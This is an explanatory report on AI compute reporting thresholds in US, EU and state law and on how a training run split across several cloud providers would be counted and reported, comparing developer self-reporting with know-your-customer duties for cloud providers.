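# Compute reporting duties when a training run is split across several cloud providers

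## Training compute, cloud suppliers and the ways a run can be divided

A compute reporting duty is a legal rule that requires a company to tell a government when someone trains an artificial intelligence model with more than a set amount of computation. The United States introduced the first such threshold in 2023, and the European Union adopted one in 2024. The duty can fall on the developer, which trains the model, or on the cloud provider, which rents out the machines (a service that US rules call infrastructure as a service, or IaaS). If one provider hosts the whole training run, the government would receive much the same figure from either company, since both could count the same chips over the same days. The choice matters more when the developer splits the run across several providers, because each provider then knows only its own portion, which can be below the legal threshold even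 when the total is far above it.

### What a training run is and how to count it

A training run is the computation that turns an untrained neural network into a working model. The network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Chips run a batch of text or other data through the network, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat with new batches for weeks or months. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition, such as 3.5 × 7.1, is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model.

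*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists factors that determine a training run's total compute, including the size of the network, the volume of data, the number of times the run reuses the data and the training algorithm. It does not list who owns the chips or how many buildings they are in. A FLOP threshold therefore applies to a divided run just as it does to an undivided one, provided that someone adds up the compute used in each part.

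FLOP measures the amount of work a chip has done, while FLOP per second measures its speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; operations per second would be its speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) writes FLOP for the work and FLOPS for the speed, but even specialists confuse the two. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes compute thresholds as operations per second. Reaching 10^26 operations per second would take something like a hundred billion of the chips in the example below.

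There is also no agreed standard for which compute to count. Developers usually begin with pre-training, a long run over a broad dataset, and then improve the model with fine-tuning on narrower data and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good answers. According to the law-journal article, published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and later improvements. The EU AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The difference matters for divided runs because a developer can easily pre-train a model with one provider and fine-tune it with another. If only pre-training counts, the compute from the two providers does not need to be added together.

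Governments care about a run's total compute because it is an early, rough sign of what the model will be able to do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's error on data it has not seen falls as compute, data and weights increase together. Practical abilities follow less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests score answers. Whatever the cause, compute is only loosely linked to ability, and small models can sometimes do a great deal, so the law-journal article treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as a measure of danger. The reasons for using compute as a filter are mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before training begins, an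 inspector can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies because they cannot afford to reach it.

The arithmetic takes one line:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the number format common in training. No run reaches the peak, since chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 40 per cent of peak, each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5×10^21 FLOP in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 3×10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 87,000 chips for a hundred days. At 30 per cent of peak, it would need about 116,000.

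### One run divided among four providers

If the developer splits this run of 3×10^26 FLOP equally among four cloud providers, each performs 7.5×10^25 FLOP, the work of about 21,750 H100s over a hundred days. The whole run is three times the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, but each part is below it. Each part is still well above 10^25 FLOP, the point at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If a reporting rule applied its threshold to each provider's share separately, this split would therefore avoid reporting under the American threshold but not under the European one. To bring each part under 10^25 FLOP, the developer would need more than thirty providers.

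The developer can divide the run sequentially or in parallel. In sequential division the providers take turns. The first might run all 87,000 chips for 25 days and save a checkpoint, a file holding the partly trained weights and whatever else the training software needs to resume. The developer copies the file to the second provider, which continues the training, and so on to the fourth. In parallel division all four providers work at once, with 21,750 chips each for the full hundred days, and their machines exchange updates so that they keep training a single model. Sequential division needs a few large file transfers, while parallel division faces technical limits because it needs traffic between the providers throughout the run, over links much slower than those inside a data centre. Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as any amount of compute that works as a single system, even across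 distant sites, but add that AI clusters typically sit together in large data centres to reduce communication overhead.

A developer can use either method without intending to avoid the law. Dividing a run to stay below a threshold is structuring, a term from money-laundering law for breaking up a large cash deposit so that no single deposit triggers a report. A developer that divides a run because no provider has enough chips available would leave much the same trace in each provider's records.

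Three arrangements are often confused, although they have different consequences for reporting. In the first, a developer has several suppliers, whatever it uses each one for. In the second, it gives them different jobs, such as training its next model with one while another runs finished models for customers (inference). Each training run still sits with one provider, which could in principle count all of its compute. In the third, a single model is trained on the machines of two or more providers. Only this third arrangement is a divided run, which requires someone to add up the compute used at each provider. The border between the second and third depends on the counting rule, since pre-training with one provider and fine-tuning with another are two jobs under a narrow rule and a sequentially divided run under a broad one.

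### The suppliers of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first arrangement is now normal among the largest developers. In a funding announcement of 31 March, OpenAI (2026) named five cloud suppliers: Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services (AWS), CoreWeave and Google Cloud. It said that it had moved beyond "a small number of core providers" over the preceding fifteen months. In November, TensorWave also agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

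Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed far more in October 2026 in the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The table lists the main contracts, taken from the summary of that filing in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| Supplier | Chips | Stated sum | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, as leased equipment | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases |
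| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 |
| Google | Google TPUs | at least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | AWS chips, Trainium among them | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 |
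| AMD | AMD | expected to exceed $20 billion | first capacity in 2027 |

Small firms also supply compute. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a six-year agreement with a newcomer called Volta.

Companies and reporters give commercial reasons for using several suppliers, mainly a shortage of capacity. OpenAI had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because, its chief executive Sam Altman said, it had "run out of GPUs". Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* describes how the company renegotiated its contract with Microsoft some months later so that it could buy elsewhere. Anthropic says that customer demand consistently exceeds the compute it has. Electricity also limits capacity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* reports that OpenAI's staff spent 2025 looking for sites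 of 800 megawatts or more where power would arrive in 2026 and 2027. It adds that the company ended up renting because lenders offered markedly better terms when a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease.

Price and chip type are also major reasons for using several cloud suppliers. OpenAI (2025) cited price, performance, scale and security when it announced a $38 billion agreement with AWS. Anthropic (2026) says that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs so that it can match each workload to the most suitable chip. A developer may also want to depend less on any one supplier, particularly a rival, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft are to Anthropic.

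There is good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic place different jobs with different suppliers. OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia, announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), sets aside three gigawatts for inference and two for training. Its contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, reportedly worth $10 billion or more, adds capacity to the part of its system that answers users, according to TechInformed. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to chips across its providers, and it told investors that it manages them all as "a single, fungible pool", according to the filing quoted in Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*.

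That phrase does not establish that Anthropic's training runs move freely across suppliers, though it could suggest it. A pool is fungible in the relevant sense if the company can send one job to Google and the next to Amazon, without splitting either. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst cited by Mint, says that switching between chip platforms remains difficult, more so for training a model than for running one. Anthropic still calls Amazon its primary training partner. Its best-known training cluster there, Project Rainier, spans several US data centres, but Anthropic describes it as a project with Amazon, so one provider could count all of it. Claude is also a family of models, so the statement that Anthropic trains Claude on three kinds of chip is true even if each model is trained on only one kind.

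Splitting a run across providers is a little more plausible for OpenAI. Its training fleet runs on Nvidia chips, and it has Nvidia systems at Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and AWS, so it would not have to combine different kinds of chips. The AWS clusters are meant for training future models as well as serving ChatGPT. But OpenAI would not need more than one provider for a run the size of the example, since AWS says it has operated clusters of more than 500,000 chips. A shortage of capacity would push a developer to split a run only if the run were much larger or the developer's existing contracts were already full.

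### What the developer and the provider each know

Sastry and colleagues list reporting by cloud providers and by developers as a single mechanism for giving governments a view of AI development, but providers and developers hold different information.

The developer knows which suppliers it used, how many chips worked on the model and for how long, and what share of peak performance they achieved. It can calculate total training compute from these figures and check the result against an estimate based on the network's design and the quantity of data. In the four-provider example, only the developer can work out the total of 3×10^26 FLOP. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) found that most well-known commercial models have no published figure for training FLOP, so a government that wants one generally has to demand it.

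The provider knows who its customer is (or at least who signs the contract), which chips it has supplied, and for how many hours. These records give an upper limit on the FLOP used, but to work out the actual number the provider also needs to know what share of peak speed the chips reached. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that providers can easily identify the accumulated FLOP because they bill for chips by the hour, which is too optimistic, at least for the example. Each of the four providers would bill about 52 million chip-hours. At the H100's peak speed this comes to 1.9×10^26 FLOP, well above the American threshold, but the chips would actually perform 7.5×10^25, which is below it.

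The invoice also does not show what the chips were doing. Answering a popular model's users can, over time, take several orders of magnitude more compute than training the model, so 52 million chip-hours might contain no training at all. Under the long contracts now common, the hours may not even reflect use. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

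A provider has none of the other three providers' records. It may well know from the press that its customer has other suppliers, but not which job the customer has placed with each. Developers have commercial reasons to keep it that way. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) highlights a warning to investors in Anthropic's prospectus that the big cloud companies may "gain insight" into its compute requirements and use it to compete. The article also describes a venture called Anthropic Direct, under which partners will secure buildings and power and run data centres from which Anthropic leases its compute. Anthropic expects this to make up a growing share of its compute spending. It is not obvious that such a partner, or Broadcom leasing out equipment, would count as a cloud provider.

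## The view that developers' own reports are enough

The simplest way to cover a split training run is to make the developer report it. A developer that splits training among four cloud providers has to decide how much each will do, so it has to know the total. If the law applies the threshold to the model and requires the developer to report, the four shares in the example count together as 3×10^26 FLOP wherever the developer bought them, and no provider needs to know about the others.

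On this view, structuring, or splitting an activity to stay below a reporting threshold, is a danger only when the party filing the report sees just part of the activity. Money-laundering law has this problem because the bank files the report and sees one deposit at a time. A depositor who had to declare all his cash himself would gain nothing by spreading it over several branches. He could still lie, but a false declaration is easier to punish than a suspicious pattern of deposits.

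Developer reporting also covers companies that have no cloud provider. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, in data centres it runs, so no outside supplier could report on it. This approach avoids having to settle whether an equipment lessor such as Broadcom counts as a cloud provider. A provider that never has to find out what its customers are training also cannot use that knowledge to compete with them, which is the danger Anthropic described to its investors.

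Lawmakers have mostly accepted this reasoning. The US federal government put the reporting duty on developers from 2023 to 2025, and the European Union and three American states have done so since. Whether each rule counts the total compute of a run split across providers depends on a few words in its text.

### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Congress had passed no law on large AI models, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry in the interest of national defence. Section 4.2(a) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". These are, roughly, large general-purpose models that perform well,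 or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or the economy.

These companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from attack, and who owned and held the model's weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. A cloud provider could have reported very little of this. It does not run its customers' safety tests, and it learns of a planned run only when the customer orders chips, and perhaps not even then.

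Section 4.2(b) set the threshold that would apply until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. The duty covered "any model that was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. The threshold applied to the model, and the clause set no condition on who owned the machines, how many suppliers there were or where the machines stood, so a run split across four providers' chips would meet it just as an undivided run would. The clause included integer operations, which a count of FLOP alone would miss, because chips can do some of the work of training in whole-number arithmetic.

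For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. At the 40 per cent of peak speed assumed in the example, 29 H100 chips would reach that figure in a hundred days. A provider with tens of thousands of chips has no reason to notice a job of that size, and a developer could place it with almost any provider or easily split it among several. Any report of such a run would therefore have to come from the developer.

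The order did put one reporting duty on suppliers. Section 4.2(a) also covered those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster, and many such owners are cloud providers. Owners had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power, but did not have to report anything about the customers who used it.

The default definition of a cluster required the machines to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and together to have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, or about 100,000 H100s. The example run of 87,000 chips would fall short of that capacity even if one provider hosted everything in one building. The version of the run at 30 per cent of peak speed, which uses 116,000 chips, would exceed it on a single site.

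If four providers trained that less efficient run in parallel, each would hold about 29,000 of the chips, so none would have a reportable cluster on account of the run. If they took turns, each would need all 116,000 and would have to report its cluster if the chips were on one site. The developer's own duty would be the same either way. The cluster duty also misses developers who train for longer on fewer chips. A single site with 21,750 H100s has about a fifth of the capacity in the definition, yet it would pass 10^26 FLOP after about 133 days.

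The single-site condition therefore did not weaken the model duty, because the order did not make that duty depend on it. The condition also appears in section 4.2(c), the order's separate instruction on cloud providers with foreign customers, as part of the definition of the models those providers would have to report.

### The 2024 survey and the proposal for quarterly reports

The Commerce Department began collecting information before it had written a rule. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The Defense Production Act bars publication of the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence, so the public does not know which companies reported or whether any had split a run across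 providers.

In the proposed rule it issued that September, printed in the Federal Register (2024), BIS estimated that between zero and fifteen companies were above the model or cluster thresholds. It added that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the compute of "all or virtually all models in use". The survey answers probably dealt more with plans, clusters and security than with finished models above that threshold.

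The September proposal would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly reporting. A company would email BIS by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January if it was carrying out a reportable activity or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions covering the same matters as the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After reporting something, a company would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so for seven quarters in a row. BIS estimated that this would take the new respondents about 5,000 hours a year in total. If fifteen companies reported, each would spend roughly 330 hours a year, which is trivial for firms that sign computing contracts worth billions of dollars.

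These figures are good evidence for relying on developers' own reports. The government could cover the whole field by writing to a dozen or so companies, and it could learn of a training run half a year before the run began. A cloud provider cannot give such early warning of a customer's plans.

The proposal also defined training very broadly, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Its examples were unsupervised learning in pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback in fine-tuning. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. A note counted that step as two operations, so that a developer could not halve its total by counting it as one.

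For divided runs, though, the proposal's trigger was weaker than the order's. The order applied to any *model* trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the proposal applied to a company "conducting any AI model training run" above that figure. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP at one provider and then uses 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning at another. The total of 1.2×10^26 is over the order's threshold. Under the proposal, the developer might have argued that it had conducted two runs, each below the threshold, because the definition did not specify whether successive training processes on one model counted as one run or several.

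That argument would be much weaker for the example run. Four providers that train in parallel are plainly carrying out one run. Four that take turns at the same pre-training job, each continuing from the last one's checkpoint, are also carrying out one run, with three interruptions. In any case, BIS most likely meant to count the total. It had asked for comments on the thresholds, and one sentence in a final rule could have fixed the wording.

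The proposal also changed the cluster definition, but in the opposite direction. It dropped the requirement that the machines sit in one data centre and raised the networking speed to more than 300 gigabits per second. Machines had only to be "transitively connected", meaning that a chain of fast links joined them, even if no direct link did. A provider that had joined several sites with links of that speed might therefore have had to report them as one cluster. The proposal did not say how this would apply to joined sites belonging to four different providers, each of which would possess only its own part of the cluster.

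Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. It does not appear to have finalised the proposal since. BIS's legal authority for the rule comes from the Defense Production Act, not the order, so a later administration could revive the proposed quarterly reports without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

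The current federal arrangement is voluntary and does not depend on compute. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, expands national security oversight of advanced models but does not license them or require clearance before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agencies use a classified process to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. A developer that trained the example model today would have no duty under either order to tell the federal government how much compute it had used.

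### The EU's two-week notice

Europe still requires the kind of report that the United States dropped, and with a lower threshold. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a model's "provider" as the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even if that company owns no chips. To avoid confusion with cloud providers, the text below calls this company the "developer".

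Article 51 covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk, which must meet extra safety duties. A model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The word "cumulative" makes explicit that compute is added up, which the American order left readers to infer from the way its threshold applied to the model. It also settles the argument about successive runs, since pre-training at one provider and fine-tuning at another count toward the same total. Article 51 mentions only floating-point operations, a narrower unit than in the American texts.

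Article 52 then requires the developer to notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include the information necessary to demonstrate that the condition is met. A developer that relies on the compute presumption will therefore have to give some account of the compute. This is the closest thing to a compute report now in force in any of the laws described here.

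A developer may argue in its notice that its model, although above the threshold, does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the argument if it finds it too weak. Article 52 does not provide for a similar argument based on where the computing took place. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other criteria, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. If a developer fails to give a required notice, the Commission can designate the model once it becomes aware of it.

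Cloud providers have no part in this procedure. Articles 51 to 55 set out how the Act classifies general-purpose models and what their developers must do, and they impose no duties on a company for supplying computing capacity. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have duties under these articles only for their own models. Article 55 does require the developer of a model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". A developer that rents from four providers would have to ensure that protection at all four, presumably through its contracts, which gives it another reason to keep track of where its training happens.

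The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this part. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) responded to delayed technical standards and a compliance burden that was heavier than expected. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published a version of the Act with every change marked, updated to 30 July, which shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law, by adopting a delegated act, but the July text still has the original number.

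### State laws that use compute to decide who is covered

California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, 2025). It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that was trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The definition directly addresses divided work by requiring the total to include the computing for "the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum interprets this as a cumulative count, like the European one, in *California's SB 53*.

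*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that under California's previous attempt, Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a distinct covered model only if it used more than 3×10^25 operations. Otherwise, the result would have been a derivative of the original. SB 53 has no such threshold for fine-tuning and adds the later compute to the earlier total.

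The act covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, compute above the threshold. The intention test works only for developers, because a cloud provider that has rented out 21,750 chips for a hundred days cannot know whether the customer plans to stop at 7.5×10^25 FLOP or continue training elsewhere.

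But California uses its compute threshold only to decide who has duties, and does not require anyone to report the compute. When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counted together with their affiliates, must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. None of these documents has to include a FLOP figure or a list of suppliers.

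New York passed its own law in 2025 and later amended it to match California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the same threshold of 10^26 operations and says the act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York".

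Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original New York text also had a spending test, which defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Spending can be added up across suppliers as easily as FLOPs, and invoices are easier to check than the share of its peak speed that a chip reached. The example run uses about 209 million chip-hours, so it would cost more than $100 million at any price above 48 cents per chip-hour. New York dropped the spending test when it adopted California's definitions.

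The New York act adds a filing to the California model. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, large frontier developers must submit a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, and the regulator may consider further reporting requirements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a section on rulemaking authority, so New York may be able to require a compute figure later by regulation.

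Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two states. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier models. Large developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency by the same date, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, and must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The duties these firms describe include safety disclosures, incident reports and audits but not reports of training compute, although an auditor might well ask how a developer calculated its compute.

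### The four-provider run under each law

All of these laws cover the example run, and splitting it gives the developer no advantage under any of them. The laws differ in how soon the government learns of the run and whether it ever receives a figure for the compute used.

| Rule | What it counts | Example run | When the government hears | Compute information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded January 2025) | operations used to train the model | 3 times the threshold | while the developer plans or trains | required as part of reports on training activities, with no set figure |
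| Commerce proposal, September 2024 (never in force) | operations in a training run | 3 times the threshold | up to six months before training | notice that the run exceeds 10^26, then answers to questions |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | cumulative FLOP | 30 times the threshold | within two weeks of the developer knowing | evidence that the model meets the condition |
| California SB 53 | original training plus later modifications | 3 times the threshold | at release, through a public report | none |
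| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | as in California | 3 times the threshold | through disclosure statements | none apparent |

At a steady pace, the run uses 3×10^24 FLOP a day, so it passes the European threshold on the fourth day and the American threshold of 10^26 on the thirty-fourth. If the providers take turns of 25 days each, the run passes the American threshold on the second provider's machines, when that provider has contributed only 2.5×10^25 FLOP. The second provider cannot tell from its own records when this happens, but the developer can work out the hour because it also has the logs from the first 25 days.

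In Europe, the two-week notification period would normally begin before training rather than on its fourth day, because the developer knows the model will pass 10^25 once it commits to a run of 3×10^26. Under the Commerce proposal, a developer planning to train from 1 June to early September would have had to include the run in its April notice, which covered plans up to 15 October. Both rules depend on the developer's plans, whether it uses one supplier or four.

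California would be informed last, because the transparency report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others, even though the developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts training with the intention of passing the threshold. If the developer keeps the model for its own use, it does not have to publish a transparency report, although a large developer must still summarise its assessments of the risks from that use.

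### An identified developer, within reach, that counts honestly

The argument so far assumes that there is one developer and that the government knows who it is. In 2024 BIS could send its survey only to companies that it had already identified. This was a small problem when at most fifteen firms were over the thresholds and all of them were, in the agency's words, "well-resourced technology companies". The quarterly rule would in principle have covered a company that BIS had not identified, but the government cannot notice that a report is missing if it has never heard of the developer.

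A developer can also divide the training among its own subsidiaries. Suppose a parent company sets up four subsidiaries, and each rents from one provider and carries out a quarter of the training. The definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53 adds up all the compute behind the finished model, so the model is over the threshold. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used or intends to use that much compute, and on a strict reading none of the four subsidiaries qualifies. SB 53 adds up revenue across affiliates, but not compute. A court might well hold that the parent "initiated the training" and is the developer, so a company would be unwise to rely on the opposite ruling.

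The European rule is stronger on this point. The duty falls on whoever places the model on the market under its own name, and the cumulative count covers all the compute used to train the model, however many companies took part.

The reach of each law is a more serious limit. The Commerce proposal applied to "covered U.S. persons", which meant American citizens, permanent residents and entities, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A foreign company that rented American chips from abroad would have fallen outside it. Section 4.2(c) of the order was evidently meant to fill this gap. It would have had cloud providers report foreign companies' runs, while American developers reported their own. That is hard to square with the claim that developers' reports are always enough, though it fits the narrower claim that they are enough for developers within the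 law's reach.

The AI Act reaches further because it also applies to developers outside the EU that offer their models there. Such a developer must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market, and the Commission can deal directly with that representative. The Act does not cover a developer that never offers its model in the EU. This limit is reasonable for a law about products, but a government that wants to know about every very large training run in the world will not learn about that developer's runs from the Act. New York's law likewise requires some connection with the state.

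Finally, the developer has to count its compute honestly. In each of these regimes, the developer works out its own total and uses it to decide whether it has a duty. California's SB 53 addresses this difficulty by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027. The review must take into account whether outsiders can determine who is covered, with the aim of definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". For now, a company that wrongly concludes it is below 10^26 does not have to file its calculation anywhere, so there is no filing to check against a cloud provider's records.

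## The view that cloud providers should identify customers and pool reports

Even when a developer files nothing, its cloud providers have contracts and invoices for the chips it used. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government use these records by having providers run a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme. Such a scheme requires a supplier to verify its customers' identities and, in some versions, to report certain uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea into a standing role for providers between developers and regulators.

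Heim and colleagues intend the scheme to supplement developers' own reports. They object that the American order and the EU's AI Act rely on the developer's word. The order required developers to report their safety tests and security measures but specified no way for anyone to verify those reports. A provider could compare a developer's declaration with its own records, much as a tax office compares a worker's return with the employer's.

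A provider could also alert officials to a developer that had declared nothing, because providers have contracts with all their customers, including those officials have never heard of.

### How many companies would have to take part

The proposal depends on the number of companies involved being small. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few firms can afford to buy, house and power them. Heim and fellow researcher Konstantin Pilz, interviewed for Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, estimate that around a dozen companies have enough data-centre capacity, even if each spreads a run over several sites. Banking regulators, by comparison, supervise thousands of firms.

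The market may be becoming less concentrated. According to Nvidia statements collected by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing industry, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Oracle and Meta together accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026, and other customers led the growth. The market is somewhat more concentrated than that share suggests, because Google and Amazon also use chips of their own design, and many of the other buyers are presumably too small to host a frontier training run.

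But no single provider has to host all of a divided run. In the four-provider example, each provider supplies about 21,750 H100s, a quarter of the total, and more companies can supply that many than can supply 87,000. The estimate of a dozen is therefore weaker evidence that governments could watch divided runs than that they could watch undivided ones.

### The scheme, step by step

Under the 2023 proposal, the provider's duties would begin when a customer wants more compute than a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested should start at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. The provider would collect the customer's name, proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors. It would also collect the home address, nationality, date of birth and identity number of key staff and of every beneficial owner, meaning a person who exercises substantial control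 over the company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. It would check these details against domestic and foreign government registries and ask what the compute is for. If the customer plans to sublet the capacity, the provider would look into who will use it.

The provider then monitors the customer's usage. Orders of this size usually go through a sales team, so the provider tends to know about them in advance. If it does not, Egan and Heim propose that it add up the customer's chip-hours and set warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access. The provider would also look for use that does not fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training on chips rented to run finished models, although it is uncertain how well providers can recognise training.

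Providers would keep records of whom they served and whom they refused. Heim and colleagues would leave most of these records with the provider until a warrant or a specific legal duty required it to hand them over. After an accident, for instance, investigators could use them to trace a harmful model to the company that trained it.

Under the 2023 proposal, a provider would report only customers that match a "high-risk" profile defined by the government, which is narrower than a compute reporting duty. Possible criteria include a place on the Entity List (the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods), strong ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, and a request for far more compute than it takes to train the leading models of the day. A well-known American developer ordering a normal amount of compute for a frontier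 model might match none of these, so the government might not learn of the example run even if one provider hosted all of it.

Heim and colleagues go further. They propose that the developer tell the provider what it is using the compute for, and that the provider check this against its records. Any mismatch would go to the regulator. They also accept that regulators may want providers to report large training runs routinely.

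The last step is to refuse service. Heim and colleagues compare this to airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny boarding to people who break the rules. A provider could slow a customer's work, suspend it or close the account. It could also demand proof that the developer had notified the government before releasing the chips for a run above the threshold. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the US government would need new legal powers to make providers stop a domestic developer.

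The demand for proof is the strongest part of the scheme against a developer that stays silent, because the developer cannot get the chips until it reports. But it would do nothing in the example, because each of the four providers supplies 7.5×10^25 FLOP and would have no reason to ask for proof.

### What banks do about divided deposits

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on banking. US banks must verify their customers' identities, examine risky customers more closely, and report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Customers soon began splitting transactions to stay under that threshold. US law now treats this practice, called structuring, as a crime, even though each transaction is unremarkable on its own.

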